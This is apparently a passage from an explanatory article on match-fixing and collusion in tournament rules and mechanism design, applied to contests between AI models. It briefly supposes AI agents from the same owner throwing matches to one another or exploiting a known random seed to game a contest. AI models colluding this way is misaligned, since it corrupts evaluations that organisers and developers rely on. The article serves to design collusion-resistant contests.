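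chance of winning = 2 × number of wins / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

A match between members of a coalition adds one win to their combined total whoever wins it, so a coalition of any size gains nothing by fixing its own matches. But an unbeaten player wins the tournament with a probability of only 2/*n*, or 20% in a field of ten. Altman and Kleinberg proved that no rule can guarantee an unbeaten player a higher probability if it also prevents coalitions of three from gaining by fixing matches.

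If a rule has to resist match-fixing only by pairs, it can guarantee an unbeaten player at most a 2/3 chance of winning. The three-player cycle again proves this. Suppose an unbeaten player wins with probability at least α. Any pair in the cycle can make one of its members unbeaten by fixing their match, so the pair must already have a joint chance of at least α, or it would gain from the fix. Each player is in two pairs, so the three joint chances add up to at most 2, and α is at most 2/3. For five and six players, Altman and Kleinberg found by computer that the best rules reach about 0.65, but only if the organiser may sometimes award no title.

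Sports fans would not long accept a rule that can deny an unbeaten team the title. In 2008 the University of Utah's American football team won all 13 of its games but was left out of the national championship game because critics thought its schedule was weak. Florida, which had lost once, took the title, and the organisers had to reconsider how they chose the finalists. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep the guarantee that an unbeaten player wins and accept that players can sometimes gain by fixing matches. They think weakening the guarantee makes more sense in elections, where nobody may ever see the pairwise results.

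### Larger coalitions

Schneider and colleagues generalised the cycle to coalitions of *k* players. Seat 2*k* − 1 players in a circle, and let each beat the next *k* − 1 players clockwise and lose to the *k* − 1 before it. Any player can become unbeaten if the *k* − 1 players who beat it all agree to lose instead, which makes a coalition of *k*. There are 2*k* − 1 such coalitions, one for each player, and every player belongs to *k* of them. The average joint chance of a coalition is therefore at most *k*/(2*k* − 1), and some coalition has no more than that. By making one member unbeaten it gains at least

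1 − *k*/(2*k* − 1) = (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1).

This is 1/3 for a pair, 2/5 for three players and 9/19 (about 47%) for ten. It approaches 1/2 as the coalition grows but never reaches it. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that for each coalition size, some Condorcet-consistent rule would hold the gain to exactly this amount.

The conjecture was wrong. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, proved that for some *k*, no Condorcet-consistent rule holds the gain to 1/2. Suppose there were a rule that did so for every coalition. Any player, together with everyone who beat it, can make that player unbeaten, so this group must already have a joint chance of at least 1/2. Schvartzman and colleagues tightened the condition by replacing each player with a large group of copies, whose results against one another follow the circular pattern above.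 To make one copy unbeaten, the coalition needs every copy of the players who beat the original, but only about half of the copy's own group. As the groups grow, the condition for each original player *i* approaches

(joint chance of the players who beat *i*) + ½ × (chance of *i*) ≥ ½.

For any tournament, exactly one set of chances meets this condition for every player and adds up to 1. These chances define a rule, and if any rule could hold the gain to 1/2 for every coalition, this one would. But a computer search found a six-player tournament in which three colluders gain more than 1/2 under it. Replacing each player with 313 copies proves the theorem, which rules out a limit of 1/2 when 939 of 1,878 players can collude.

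Schvartzman and colleagues admit that it is hard to imagine 939 teams fixing a real tournament. They also searched fields and coalitions of up to seven teams and found several candidate rules that kept the gain to 1/2, so the theorem has little bearing on small contests. Such a large coalition is more plausible among AI agents, because one owner could enter hundreds of copies of a model in a contest that doesn't limit entries. Schvartzman and colleagues also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that limits the gain to 2/3 for coalitions of any size.

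### Groups that feed a knockout

So far, a player acting alone has had no reason to lose. That changes when more than one player advances from a group to a knockout, because an upset in another group can make finishing lower in the group more attractive, as it did for the badminton pairs in London.

Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin's *The "No Justice in the Universe" Phenomenon* gives the example of the 2006 Olympic ice hockey tournament, where four teams advanced from each group of six. Sweden lost its last group match 3–0 to Slovakia and finished third. It therefore met Switzerland in the quarter-final instead of Canada, although Switzerland had finished above Canada in the other group. Sweden beat Switzerland 6–2 and later won the gold medal. In 2011 Peter Forsberg, a Swedish star, seemed to admit that the team had lost to Slovakia on purpose, though people still disagree about what he meant.

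Hegarty and colleagues cite an example by the mathematician Allen Schwenk with eight players, all ranked correctly by strength. In a knockout with the standard seeding, the second-best player had a better chance of winning the tournament than the best. The best player might therefore want to lose a preliminary match to get the second seed, even if there had been no upsets until then.

Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proved that when the top two in each group go through, no format can remove every incentive to lose on purpose while meeting some reasonable conditions, such as treating the groups alike and crowning an unbeaten player. Schneider and colleagues attribute the problem to the group stage and say that no redesign of the second stage can fix it. Under Pauly's conditions, even a random draw like the badminton federation's can't remove the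 incentive in every case.

Vong (2017), in *Strategic manipulation in tournament games*, studied tournaments with several stages in which players want to get as far as possible. He found that trying hard is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium ranking is open to manipulation, if and only if exactly one player qualifies from each group. With more qualifiers, a player may benefit from making no effort in some matches, even with no need to save energy. The group rankings can then become a poor guide to the players' strength, which would defeat the purpose of a contest meant to measure how good AI models are.

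Vong's remedy doesn't stop two players from fixing a match. If only one player qualifies from each group, a place in the next stage is a prize with a single winner. If an unbeaten player always gets that place, the argument about A, B and C applies within the group, so some pair can sometimes raise its joint chance of qualifying by at least 1/3 by fixing its match.

### How well the assumptions fit AI contests

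AI agents can play each other thousands of times, whereas the model allows each pair a single match. Hegarty and colleagues use a broader model, in which the organiser can choose each match based on earlier results and can repeat pairings, as long as the number of matches is limited. The bound of 1/3 still holds. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the format guarantees the title to a player who always beats everyone. Then A can make B the champion by losing every match between them. An honest organiser can learn more about the players' strength from more matches, but the extra matches don't reduce what a pair can gain, and they give colluders more chances to return favours.

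The timing of random draws also affects whether players should try to win. Hegarty and colleagues describe a contest with two players and one match, in which the winner takes the title with probability 0.9 and the loser with probability 0.1. If the organiser draws lots after the match, both players should try to win. If the draw comes first, one time in ten the title will go to whoever loses, and a player who learns that the draw came out this way should try to lose. An organiser who relies on randomness should therefore draw lots as late as possible and keep the random seed away from the agents.

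The model also assumes that the players know in advance who would win each match. Real results are uncertain, but Schneider and colleagues show that uncertainty never makes a rule more manipulable. The expected gain from fixing an uncertain match is the average of the gains over all the ways the tournament might turn out, and an average can't exceed the largest gain.

Uncertainty can reduce the gain, though. Suppose the favourite in each match of the three-player cycle wins with probability *q*, and the organiser draws equal lots if no player is unbeaten. By symmetry, A and B start with a joint chance of 2/3. If A agrees to lose to B, then B also beats C with probability *q* and wins the title. With probability (1 − *q*)², C beats B and A beats C, and the pair has two of the three lots. In every other case C wins. The pair's gain is therefore

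*q* + ⅔(1 − *q*)² − ⅔ = *q*(2*q* − 1)/3.

| Favourite's chance in each match | Gain from fixing A against B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% |

In this example, players can gain a lot by colluding if their results are predictable, but little if they are nearly equal. Schneider and colleagues leave open how small the best rule could make the gain if every match had some minimum chance of an upset. Developers can often play two models against each other in private before a contest, so they may know more about the likely results than sports teams do.

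Two agents entered by the same company may well care only about their joint chance of winning, but an independent agent also cares about its own. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, study players in between, who give up some of their own chance only if the pair's joint chance rises by more than λ times the sacrifice. Perfect teammates have λ = 0, and more selfish players have a higher λ. In the cycle with equal lots, A gives up 1/3 and B gains 2/3, so the pair gains 1/3, the same amount A gives up. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024) therefore proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule can deter every pair if λ is below 1. Pennock and colleagues found one that deters every pair at λ = 11. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules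 Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (2026) uses the cycle to show that a pair can sometimes multiply its joint chance by at least 3/2.

Players may also care who wins when they don't win themselves. An agent might lose to a second agent on purpose to help a third. Altman and colleagues report that the only deterministic rules safe from this kind of manipulation always produce the same winner, whatever the match results.

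The assumption of a single prize also often fails, since contests may reward several places and training usually rewards a model after every match. Extra prizes can give even a player who is not colluding a reason to lose. Krumer, Megidish and Sela analysed round-robin tournaments with four equally strong players and two identical prizes, in which effort reduces a player's payoff whether they win or lose. After some first-round results, a player can do better by losing in the second round, even though no knockout stage follows.

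Rewarding every match can avoid the conflict. Altman and Kleinberg note that a rule's probabilities can also be treated as shares of a prize. Their random-pair rule then gives a fixed reward for each win, so no coalition can raise its total by fixing matches between its members. Members could still save their strength for outsiders, as the Soviet chess players did. In training, it hardly matters that an unbeaten model receives only 2/*n* of the total reward. But a developer who uses the contest to choose one model for release will want an unbeaten model to win, and a rule that guarantees this sometimes lets a pair gain by fixing a match.

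## How close can a tournament rule come to making match-fixing worthless?

If an unbeaten player must win, there are always results from which some pair can gain at least 1/3 by fixing its match. Three simple rules never let a pair gain more than that. Each starts from the results of all the matches and uses chance to choose the winner.

### Three rules that reach the limit

In a *random single-elimination bracket*, the organiser places the players at random in a knockout bracket whose size is a power of two, and fills any spare places with byes. The winner of each match advances until one player remains.

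Schvartzman and colleagues introduced a rule called *Randomized King of the Hill*. If one of the remaining players has beaten all the others, that player wins. Otherwise the organiser picks a remaining player at random, called the "prince", and removes the prince and everyone the prince has beaten. The organiser then repeats the procedure with the players who beat the prince.

Ding and Weinberg (2021) proposed a still simpler rule, *Randomized Death Match*, in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*. The rule repeatedly draws two remaining players at random and removes the loser of their match until one player remains.

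Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, which is A's only loss. Dinev and Weinberg (2023), in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match*, calculate each player's chance of winning this tournament. Each of the six matches is equally likely to be played first.

| First player out | Chance | What happens among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A, who lost to D | 1/6 | B has beaten C and D, so B wins |
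| B, who lost to A | 1/6 | A, C and D have beaten each other in a cycle, so each wins with chance 1/3 |
| C, who lost to A and B | 2/6 | A, B and D have beaten each other in a cycle, so each wins with chance 1/3 |
| D, who lost to B and C | 2/6 | A has beaten B and C, so A wins |

A's chance of the title is therefore

1/6 × 1/3 + 2/6 × 1/3 + 2/6 = 1/2.

The same calculation gives B a 5/18 chance of winning, C 1/18 and D 1/6. A and D together have a 2/3 chance. If D now loses to A on purpose, A is unbeaten and certain to win, so the pair's chance rises by exactly 1/3.

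The other two rules give different chances from the same results:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | A and D together | After D throws its match to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bracket | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| King of the Hill | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Death Match | 1/2 | 5/18 | 1/18 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

The rules differ in fairness, as C's chance of winning shows. B beat C and also beat D, the only player C beat, so the results give no reason to think C is better than B. A player in C's position never wins under King of the Hill. C wins one time in 18 under Death Match, and such a player can also win a knockout in larger fields.

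The example also shows where the limit of 1/3 comes from. Four players can have three different first rounds, and fixing a match helps the pair in only one of them. If A meets D, D wins and then loses the final to B, so the pair is certain to miss the title without a fix and certain to win it with one. In the other two first rounds, A wins the title without help. Schneider and colleagues proved the general case by showing that, for every bracket in which a pair gains from a fix, rearranging the sections produces two brackets in which it does not. They therefore recommend publishing the bracket as late as possible, because a pair that knows it has the favourable bracket can have up to three times as much to gain from a fix.

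The proof for King of the Hill depends on whether any remaining outsider has beaten one colluder and lost to the other. If none has, the two colluders have the same record against everyone still in, and it makes no difference which of them won their match. If at least one such outsider remains, then the first time the prince is either one of these outsiders or a colluder, there are at least three candidates, all equally likely. An outsider would knock out one colluder, so the match between the two would never count. If the prince is the colluder who would lose an honest match, the partner survives when they play honestly, whereas a fix would eliminate both. The fix can help only if the prince is the colluder who would win an honest match, which happens at most a third of the time.

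### Why counting wins does badly

The most familiar round-robin rule gives the title to the player with the most wins. Schneider and colleagues show that this rule is about as easy to manipulate as a rule can be. For example, suppose eleven players sit in a circle, and each beats the next five and loses to the previous five. Everyone has five wins, so under any tie-break, at least one pair of neighbours has a combined chance of at most 2/11, or 18%, of winning the title. If the player who would have won their match throws it, the other has six wins and is certain to take the title. With *n* players, throwing a match can raise a pair's combined chance by at least 1 − 2/*n* when *n* is odd, and only slightly less when it is even.

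Picking the winner at random, with equal chances for all *n* players, whenever nobody is unbeaten is no better. If the favourite has lost only once, the player who beat it can throw that match. The favourite is then unbeaten and wins the tournament, so the pair's joint chance of winning rises from 2/*n* to 1.

Small changes to a good rule can also spoil it. If the organiser modifies Death Match so that the winner stays on to face the next random challenger, instead of drawing two new players each time, a pair can gain almost 1/2 when there are many players.

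### Three or more colluders

Dinev and Weinberg proved that under Death Match, three colluders can raise their joint chance of winning by at most 31/60, or about 52 percentage points, in a tournament of any size. A five-player tournament with colluders U, V and W and outsiders A and B reaches this limit. W beats both outsiders but loses to U and V, who each lose to both outsiders. U beats V, and A beats B. If everyone plays honestly, the colluders' joint chance of winning is 29/60. If U and V both throw their matches to W, W is unbeaten and certain to win, which is a gain of 31/60.

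*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) reduced the limit for groups of three slightly, to 1/2, while keeping the limit for pairs at 1/3. Its rule, SignificantOnly, identifies groups of two or three that could make one of their members unbeaten by fixing matches. At most six players can belong to such groups, and the rule gives them most of the probability of winning. If a pair could make a member unbeaten, each of its members has a 1/3 chance of winning. If only groups of three could, each of their members has a 1/6 chance, so a group starts with a joint chance of 1/2 and can gain at most 1/2 by making a member unbeaten. The rule can't give these groups all the probability they might want, because other players would then fix matches to get into one.

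SignificantOnly has a serious weakness as a way to choose a good player. If every player has lost at least three matches, it picks the winner from the whole field with equal probability, including whoever finished last. Death Match never does that badly, because if every member of a group has beaten everyone outside it, the winner always comes from that group. An organiser who chose SignificantOnly over Death Match would give up a lot to reduce the gain for three colluders from 52% to 50%.

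No rule can reduce that gain below 2/5, and nobody has closed the gap between 2/5 and 1/2. Mikšaník and colleagues suggest using a computer to find a very good rule for a small field, then scaling it up. The organiser splits a large field into groups, takes one finalist from each and applies the small rule to the finalists. With many groups, two colluders rarely land in the same one, so the guarantee gets only a little worse. A suitable rule for 25 players that held three colluders to 2/5 would hold them to just under 1/2 in any larger field. But the computation needed to find the small rule grows exponentially with the number of players it covers.

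The guarantees are weak for larger coalitions. Schvartzman and colleagues' rule, which limits the gain to 2/3, is not monotone. Mikšaník and colleagues generalise the knockout by having players meet in groups of *d*. A player who beats everyone else in the group advances, and if nobody does, the organiser advances a random member of the group. This rule is monotone, and it keeps the gain for coalitions of up to *d* players below a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the field. The limit is 81% for three colluders in groups of five, and 96% for five colluders in groups of seven. Mikšaník and colleagues suspect that a more careful analysis would lower these figures, but they conjecture that the true limits are above 1/2.

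### Other ways to measure the gain

All the limits so far are additive, meaning they cap how many percentage points a coalition can add to its joint chance of winning. An additive limit treats a rise from 67% to 100% the same as a rise from 0% to 33%, even though the second turns two players with no chance of the title into serious contenders. A multiplicative limit instead caps the ratio of the joint chance after the fix to the joint chance before it.

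In the four-player example, C and D have no chance of winning under the random bracket. If C throws its match to D and they meet in the first round, D reaches the final and beats A. This fix raises their joint chance from 0 to 1/3, so no multiplicative limit applies to the gain, as Pennock and colleagues observed of this rule. Under Death Match, the same fix raises their joint chance from 2/9 to 1/3, a factor of 3/2.

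*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* proves that under Death Match, a pair can raise its joint chance of winning by a factor of at most 3/2. The three-player cycle shows that no rule that crowns unbeaten players can have a lower limit, so Death Match is the best possible for pairs on both the additive and the multiplicative measure. Pennock and colleagues' earlier rule had a limit of 7/2.

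The proof considers which match the organiser draws first. Suppose X has honestly beaten Y and considers throwing the match.

- If the first draw removes an outsider, the same question arises in a smaller tournament, where the limit already holds by induction.
- If an outsider removes X or Y, the fixed match no longer matters.
- If the organiser draws X against Y, the fix means that Y survives instead of X. This is the only draw that can push the pair above the limit.

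If X has lost to two or more outsiders, Y also survives alone in the draws where those outsiders remove X, with or without the fix. Those draws make the pair's honest chance large enough to keep the ratio within 3/2. If X has lost to only one outsider and that outsider is unbeaten, the pair has no chance with or without the fix. If that outsider has been beaten, some draw removes it first, which leaves X unbeaten and makes the pair certain to win honestly. This again offsets the gain from the fix.

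A third measure uses λ from the previous section. A partly selfish player throws a match only if the pair gains more than λ times what the player gives up. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* introduced it partly because the organiser may punish the loser, or losing may damage the player's reputation. In the four-player example under Death Match, D gives up a chance of 1/6 and the pair gains 1/3, so D will agree only if λ is below 2.

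The random bracket, King of the Hill and Death Match do badly on this measure in large fields, because the λ needed to deter every pair grows at least in proportion to the number of players. A weak player who happens to have beaten the favourite has almost no chance of winning the tournament anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by throwing that match.

Pennock and colleagues' rule needs only λ = 11 in a field of any size, and *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* reduces this to 2 with a rule called BlockBonusedWinStrength. This rule gives more of the probability of winning to the players whose cooperation a fix would need. A player's basic score triples with each win, and its full score also counts the basic scores of everyone it beat. The rule then gives each "blocker", a player who has beaten somebody with exactly one loss, a bonus. A blocker could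 make that opponent unbeaten by throwing their match, but the bonus raises the blocker's own chance of winning the tournament, so it has more to lose. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, helped calculate the parameters.

For up to six players, computer searches have found rules that reach the minimum of λ = 1, where each player values its own chance of winning twice as much as its partner's. No one yet knows whether such a rule exists for every number of players.

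A guarantee on this third measure implies weaker guarantees on the other two:

deters pairs at λ → joint chance grows at most (1 + λ)-fold → gain of at most λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 2 this allows a pair to triple its joint chance of winning or to gain up to 2/3, which is much worse than Death Match. The new rule comes close to allowing that much. Suppose one player in a very large field has lost only to an average opponent, and nobody else stands out. The rule gives the average opponent a chance of about 29% and the leading player about 13%. If the opponent throws the match, the pair's joint chance rises from 42% to 100%, a gain of 58 percentage points, which is twice what the opponent gives up. An independent player with λ = 2 has no reason to throw the match, but two entries from the same owner have a reason to arrange it. An organiser who worries mainly about teammates should prefer Death Match,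 even though the new rule is better against strangers.

### Paying for every win

All these limits are above zero because the contest has one indivisible title. If the organiser instead pays a fixed amount for each win, a coalition gains nothing by fixing its own matches, as with the random-pair rule in the previous section. Five colluders always collect ten wins in total from their matches with each other, no matter who wins each match. Sumo's ranking system lacked this property because the eighth win was worth more than the others.

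Many contests must rank their players and award prizes for first, second, third and so on. In *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes*, Dale, Fielding and colleagues present a ranking rule that has the same effect as paying for wins. The rule, Nested Randomized King of the Hill, picks a player at random and ranks everyone who beat that player above it and everyone who lost to it below, then repeats this within each group until everyone is ranked. An unbeaten player always comes first.

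Under this rule, a player's average rank depends only on its number of wins:

average rank = *n* − number of wins.

Suppose the prizes fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. A player ranked *i*-th then receives (*n* − *i*)/(*n* − 1), so

average prize = number of wins/(*n* − 1).

A coalition can't change its total number of wins by fixing its own matches, so it can't change its total average prize either. Dale and colleagues proved this for coalitions of any size. Throwing matches to outsiders only reduces the total.

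In the four-player example, the prizes would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A has two wins and D has one, so together they expect 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If D throws its match to A, A has three wins and expects 1, while D has none and expects 0, so their total is still 1. With a single prize for first place, the same rule would let the pair gain 1/4.

The ranking method matters as well as the prizes. Dale and colleagues show that a ranking procedure modelled on merge sort, a standard way of sorting a list, lets a pair gain even when the prizes are evenly spaced. Under their own rule, if each prize differs from its evenly spaced value by at most 2% of the top prize, a pair can gain at most 8% of the top prize. For any other decreasing set of prizes, the limit is a third of the top prize.

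The price of this protection is a weaker reward for being the best. Suppose ten players play 45 matches for a total of $45,000:

| | Winner takes all, by Death Match | $1,000 for each win |
|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten player | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Runner-up with eight wins | $0 | $8,000 |
| Most that any pair can gain by fixing its match | $15,000 | $0 |

When the payment is per win, finishing first instead of second is worth only $1,000. Nobody will prepare a much stronger player if doing so costs more than the extra wins would bring in. If winning the tournament also brings publicity or customers, that outside value acts like an extra first prize, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Paying per win also gives an owner a reason to enter more copies of a player, since two copies that meet always earn one payment between them.

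### When results are uncertain

In the previous section's example of a three-player cycle, the pair's gain shrank as the matches became harder to predict. Ding and Weinberg proved that the formula behind that example sets the limit for any number of players. If the results are independent and no player wins any match with probability above ½ + ε, the most that a pair can gain under the random bracket or Death Match is

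ε/3 + 2ε²/3.

No rule that always picks an unbeaten player as the winner can guarantee a smaller limit. For example, if no favourite has more than a 60% chance of winning a match, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 4%. Ding and Weinberg could not establish whether King of the Hill does as well, because their method needs each player to play at most one match per round, and in King of the Hill the prince plays everyone else in a single round.

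An organiser who wants accurate results can play more games per match, which makes the better player more likely to win, but that predictability can also increase what a pair can gain by fixing the match. A player who wins 60% of single games wins about 71% of best-of-seven matches. If all the favourites are that strong, replacing single games with best-of-seven matches raises a pair's maximum gain from 4% to about 10%.

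### What an organiser of an AI contest could use

An organiser who already runs a full round robin can adopt Death Match without changing the matches, because the rule needs only the table of results and a few lines of code. If the organiser must name one winner and some entries may share an owner, Death Match is a better choice than crowning the entry with the most wins. With eleven entries, the most a pair can gain by fixing their match is 33% under Death Match, compared with at least 82% under the most-wins rule.

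Playing every match before making any random draw takes 2,016 matches for a field of 64 entries, while a live knockout or a live Death Match takes only 63. But in a live contest, colluders learn that they have drawn each other before they play, and can decide then whether a fix is worthwhile. AI matches often take little enough compute that the organiser can play all of them first.

Some organisers will dislike choosing a winner by chance after thousands of matches. If the prize is divisible, they can skip the draw and give each player a share equal to its chance of winning, as in the previous section. In the four-player example under Death Match, A would receive half the prize and B 5/18. For a large field, a program can estimate these shares by running the draw many times on the same results. The limits on players' joint chances of winning then apply to their joint shares of the prize.

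If no single winner is needed, as is usual in training, giving the same reward for every win is simpler and safer. There must be no bonus for reaching a certain number of wins or finishing first.

A contest with one valuable title still needs penalties. Under Death Match, a pair can gain up to $15,000 from a fix when the prize is $45,000. If the organiser detects one fix in five, the penalty has to be at least $75,000 to remove the incentive. If the organiser instead gave the title to whichever of eleven entries had the most wins, the necessary penalty could exceed $180,000.

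## What changes when colluders can pay each other?

The limits in the last two sections concern only a pair's joint chance of winning, as if the two colluders pooled their winnings. Economists have made the same assumption in studying auctions, public decisions and pay, and it leaves an organiser with few rules that are safe from collusion. Colluders who can make side payments need only a plan that raises their total, because members who gain can compensate those who lose.

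*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) shows how much side payments can matter. A hundred people can share the $100 cost of producing a digital good. The organiser asks each person what the good is worth to them, finds the largest group whose members would all pay an equal share of the cost, and charges them that share. Suppose the good is worth $100 to the first person, $1 to the next 98 and 99 cents to the last. If everyone is honest, the last person won't pay $1. Splitting the cost among the other 99 raises the share just above $1, so the 98 drop out too, and the first person pays the full $100 and gains nothing. But if the last person claims a value of $1, all hundred buy at $1. The last person loses one cent and the first gains $99. Without side payments, the rule is safe against coalitions because no coalition can help one member without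 hurting another. With side payments, the first person can defeat it by bribing the last with any amount between one cent and $99.

### Two bidders in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder acting alone does best to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose there are two bidders, and the item is worth 100 to one and 70 to the other.

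| | Strong bidder gains | Weak bidder gains | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Weak bidder bids 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak bidder bids 0 and receives 35 | 65 | 35 | 0 |

The weak bidder would have lost anyway, so it gives up nothing by bidding 0, and even a tiny bribe is enough. It also has no reason to break the agreement. If it takes the money and bids 70, it still loses, and to win it would have to pay 100 for something worth 70. Sealed bids therefore don't weaken this cartel. They would if the winner paid its own bid, because the strong bidder would then have to bid low to gain from the deal, and its partner could outbid it.

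### Coalitions in truthful mechanisms

The second-price auction belongs to a family called Groves mechanisms. A mechanism turns people's reports into a decision and a set of payments, and Groves mechanisms set the payments so that each person does best to report honestly. A town might use one to decide whether to build something. Residents state what the project is worth to them, using a negative number if they would pay to avoid it, and the town builds if the total is at least zero. In the best-known version, anyone whose statement changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that change causes the others.

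Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, give an example with three residents who value a town project at −3, +1 and +1. The total is −1, so the town should not build. But if the two supporters each claim +3, the total is +3 and the town builds. Neither supporter pays any tax, because the other two residents' statements add up to zero. The lie is risky, because if the opponent had said −5, the town would still build, but each supporter's statement would be decisive and each would pay a tax of 2 for a project worth 1 to them.

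Green and Laffont proved that if a mechanism must make the right decision every time and keep honesty best for each individual, it cannot also stop coalitions of even one chosen size, whether that size is two or larger. The exception is when the designer knows exactly who is colluding with whom and can treat each coalition as a single participant. The organiser of an AI contest is in this position if companies truthfully declare which entries are theirs.

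A large population also makes collusion less profitable, because a small coalition rarely changes the decision and can't predict when it will. Green and Laffont showed that as the population grows, a coalition smaller than about the sixth root of the population becomes very unlikely to gain more than a trivial amount per member. The sixth root of a million is only ten, so this result is more useful to a government than to the organiser of a contest with 20 entries.

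### Bribing one person to lie

The coalitions in Green and Laffont's theorem can coordinate all their members' reports. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, considered a much simpler kind of collusion, in which one person pays another to lie. He also dropped the requirement that the decision be a good one. Even so, in a wide range of settings, the only rules that resist bribes always choose the same outcome, whatever people report.

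If a person's report can change the decision, there is some point where a small change in the report does so. At that point the person is almost indifferent between the two outcomes, so a tiny bribe is enough to make them lie, and anyone else who cares which outcome is chosen would gain by paying it. To prevent such bribes, a rule must ensure that one person's report never causes a jump in another's payoff. When there are finitely many outcomes, the decision can only change in jumps, so nobody's report can affect anybody else's payoff.

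Schummer's theorem requires people's possible preferences to vary continuously and be sufficiently diverse. Without enough diversity, some useful rules still resist bribery. Suppose three people choose a point on a line, and each loses a dollar for every unit between the chosen point and their favourite. If their favourites are 2, 5 and 9, the median rule picks 5. Moving the choice to 6 would cost the median voter $1 and save the third person $1, so no bribe can leave both better off. But if the third person lost $2 per unit, a $1.50 bribe would leave both better off. The median rule also fails if the group can choose only whole numbers, because a median voter whose favourite is 5.5 doesn't mind whether the result is 5 or 6.

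Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reached the same conclusion as Schummer under a weaker diversity condition. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2015), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, found one of the few useful exceptions, which applies to a restricted set of preferences.

### Why only fixed prices survive

Goldberg and Hartline identified exactly which auction rules are safe from colluders who can pay each other. In their model, bidders submit sealed bids once, each wants one thing, and losers pay nothing. A rule stops every pair of bidders from raising their combined payoff by lying if and only if the seller sets each bidder's price without using anyone's bid. Any rule that is safe from pairs is also safe from coalitions of every size.

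A posted price is clearly safe, because no bidder can change what another pays. The converse is more surprising. Let *x*(*b*) be a bidder's chance of winning if it bids *b*. If its true value is *v*, Goldberg and Hartline show that bidding *b* instead costs it at most

(*b* − *v*)(*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*)).

A partner must not gain more than this, or it could pay for the lie. Now divide the distance from *v* to *b* into *k* equal steps. The rule has to be safe whatever the bidder's true value is, so the same limit applies to each step, and the partner's total gain is at most

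(*b* − *v*)(*x*(*b*) − *x*(*v*))/*k*.

This holds however large *k* is, so the partner can't gain anything. The same argument in reverse shows that it can't lose anything. One bidder's bid therefore doesn't affect another bidder's payoff.

Posted prices can cost the seller a lot of revenue. If the item could be worth anything from $1 to $100 to the buyers, no posted price guarantees the seller more than about 22% of what the best single price would have earned. If there is only one item, posted prices can't guarantee the seller any fixed fraction of what it is worth to the bidder who values it most.

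Goldberg and Hartline do better by accepting a small chance of failure. One of their auctions sells *k* identical items at a price estimated from a random sample of bidders, and the chance that *t* colluders can gain is at most proportional to *t*/*k*. This bound is useful for selling a thousand licences but not for awarding one title. Considering only collusion in which the colluders have no reason to cheat each other doesn't always give the designer more choice. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024) applied that restriction to the fees that users pay to have blockchain transactions processed, and with a single bidder they still found only posted prices.

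The equivalent of a posted price in an AI evaluation is a pass mark and a reward that the organiser fixes in advance. No agent's result then affects another's reward, so agents have nothing to sell each other. But the agents no longer compete, and the organiser has to know what a good result looks like before seeing any.

### Paying workers by rank

Employers face the same choice when deciding whether to pay workers for their own output or for outperforming each other. A rank-order tournament gives a prize, such as a promotion, to whoever performs best. It suits work whose quality is hard to prove to an outsider, because the employer has to award the prize to someone and can't save money by claiming everyone did badly.

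Chen (2005), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyses a tournament with two workers. Each privately chooses to work or shirk, and the result is either good or bad. Working costs ψ in effort and raises the chance of a good result by Δ. The worker with the better result wins a prize *T*, and a coin toss settles ties. A worker's chance of winning simplifies to

½ + ½ × (own chance of a good result − rival's chance).

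Working therefore raises the chance of winning by Δ/2 whatever the rival does, and it is worth the effort if *T* ≥ 2ψ/Δ. Suppose the chance of a good result is 80% with work and 30% without, and effort costs 10. The prize must be at least 40. With a prize of 50, the expected payoffs are:

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 15, 15 | 27.5, 12.5 |
| **A shirks** | 12.5, 27.5 | 25, 25 |

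This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each worker has a 50% chance of the prize whether both work or both shirk, so they would both gain 10 by agreeing to shirk. Without side payments, each would be tempted to break the agreement, because working while the other shirks pays 27.5 instead of 25.

A side payment removes that temptation. If the winner has to give the loser 25, each worker receives 25 whoever wins, and working costs 10 for no benefit. A larger prize doesn't help the employer, because the workers can split that too and still save 20 in effort between them.

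Ishiguro (2004), in *Collusion and discrimination in organizations*, showed that the best collusion-proof contract treats identical workers differently. As Chen restates the theorem, no collusion-proof contract can make both work. The employer can motivate only one, by leaving the other with no reason to work and therefore no reason to join a deal.

Openly favouring one worker is not enough to make both work. Suppose the favoured worker wins 60% of ties when both results are good. If both worked, the favoured worker would win about 56% of the time and the other about 44%. The colluders can instead agree not to work and to split the prize of 50 into about 28 and 22, whoever wins. Each then gets as much of the prize as they would expect from working, without the effort.

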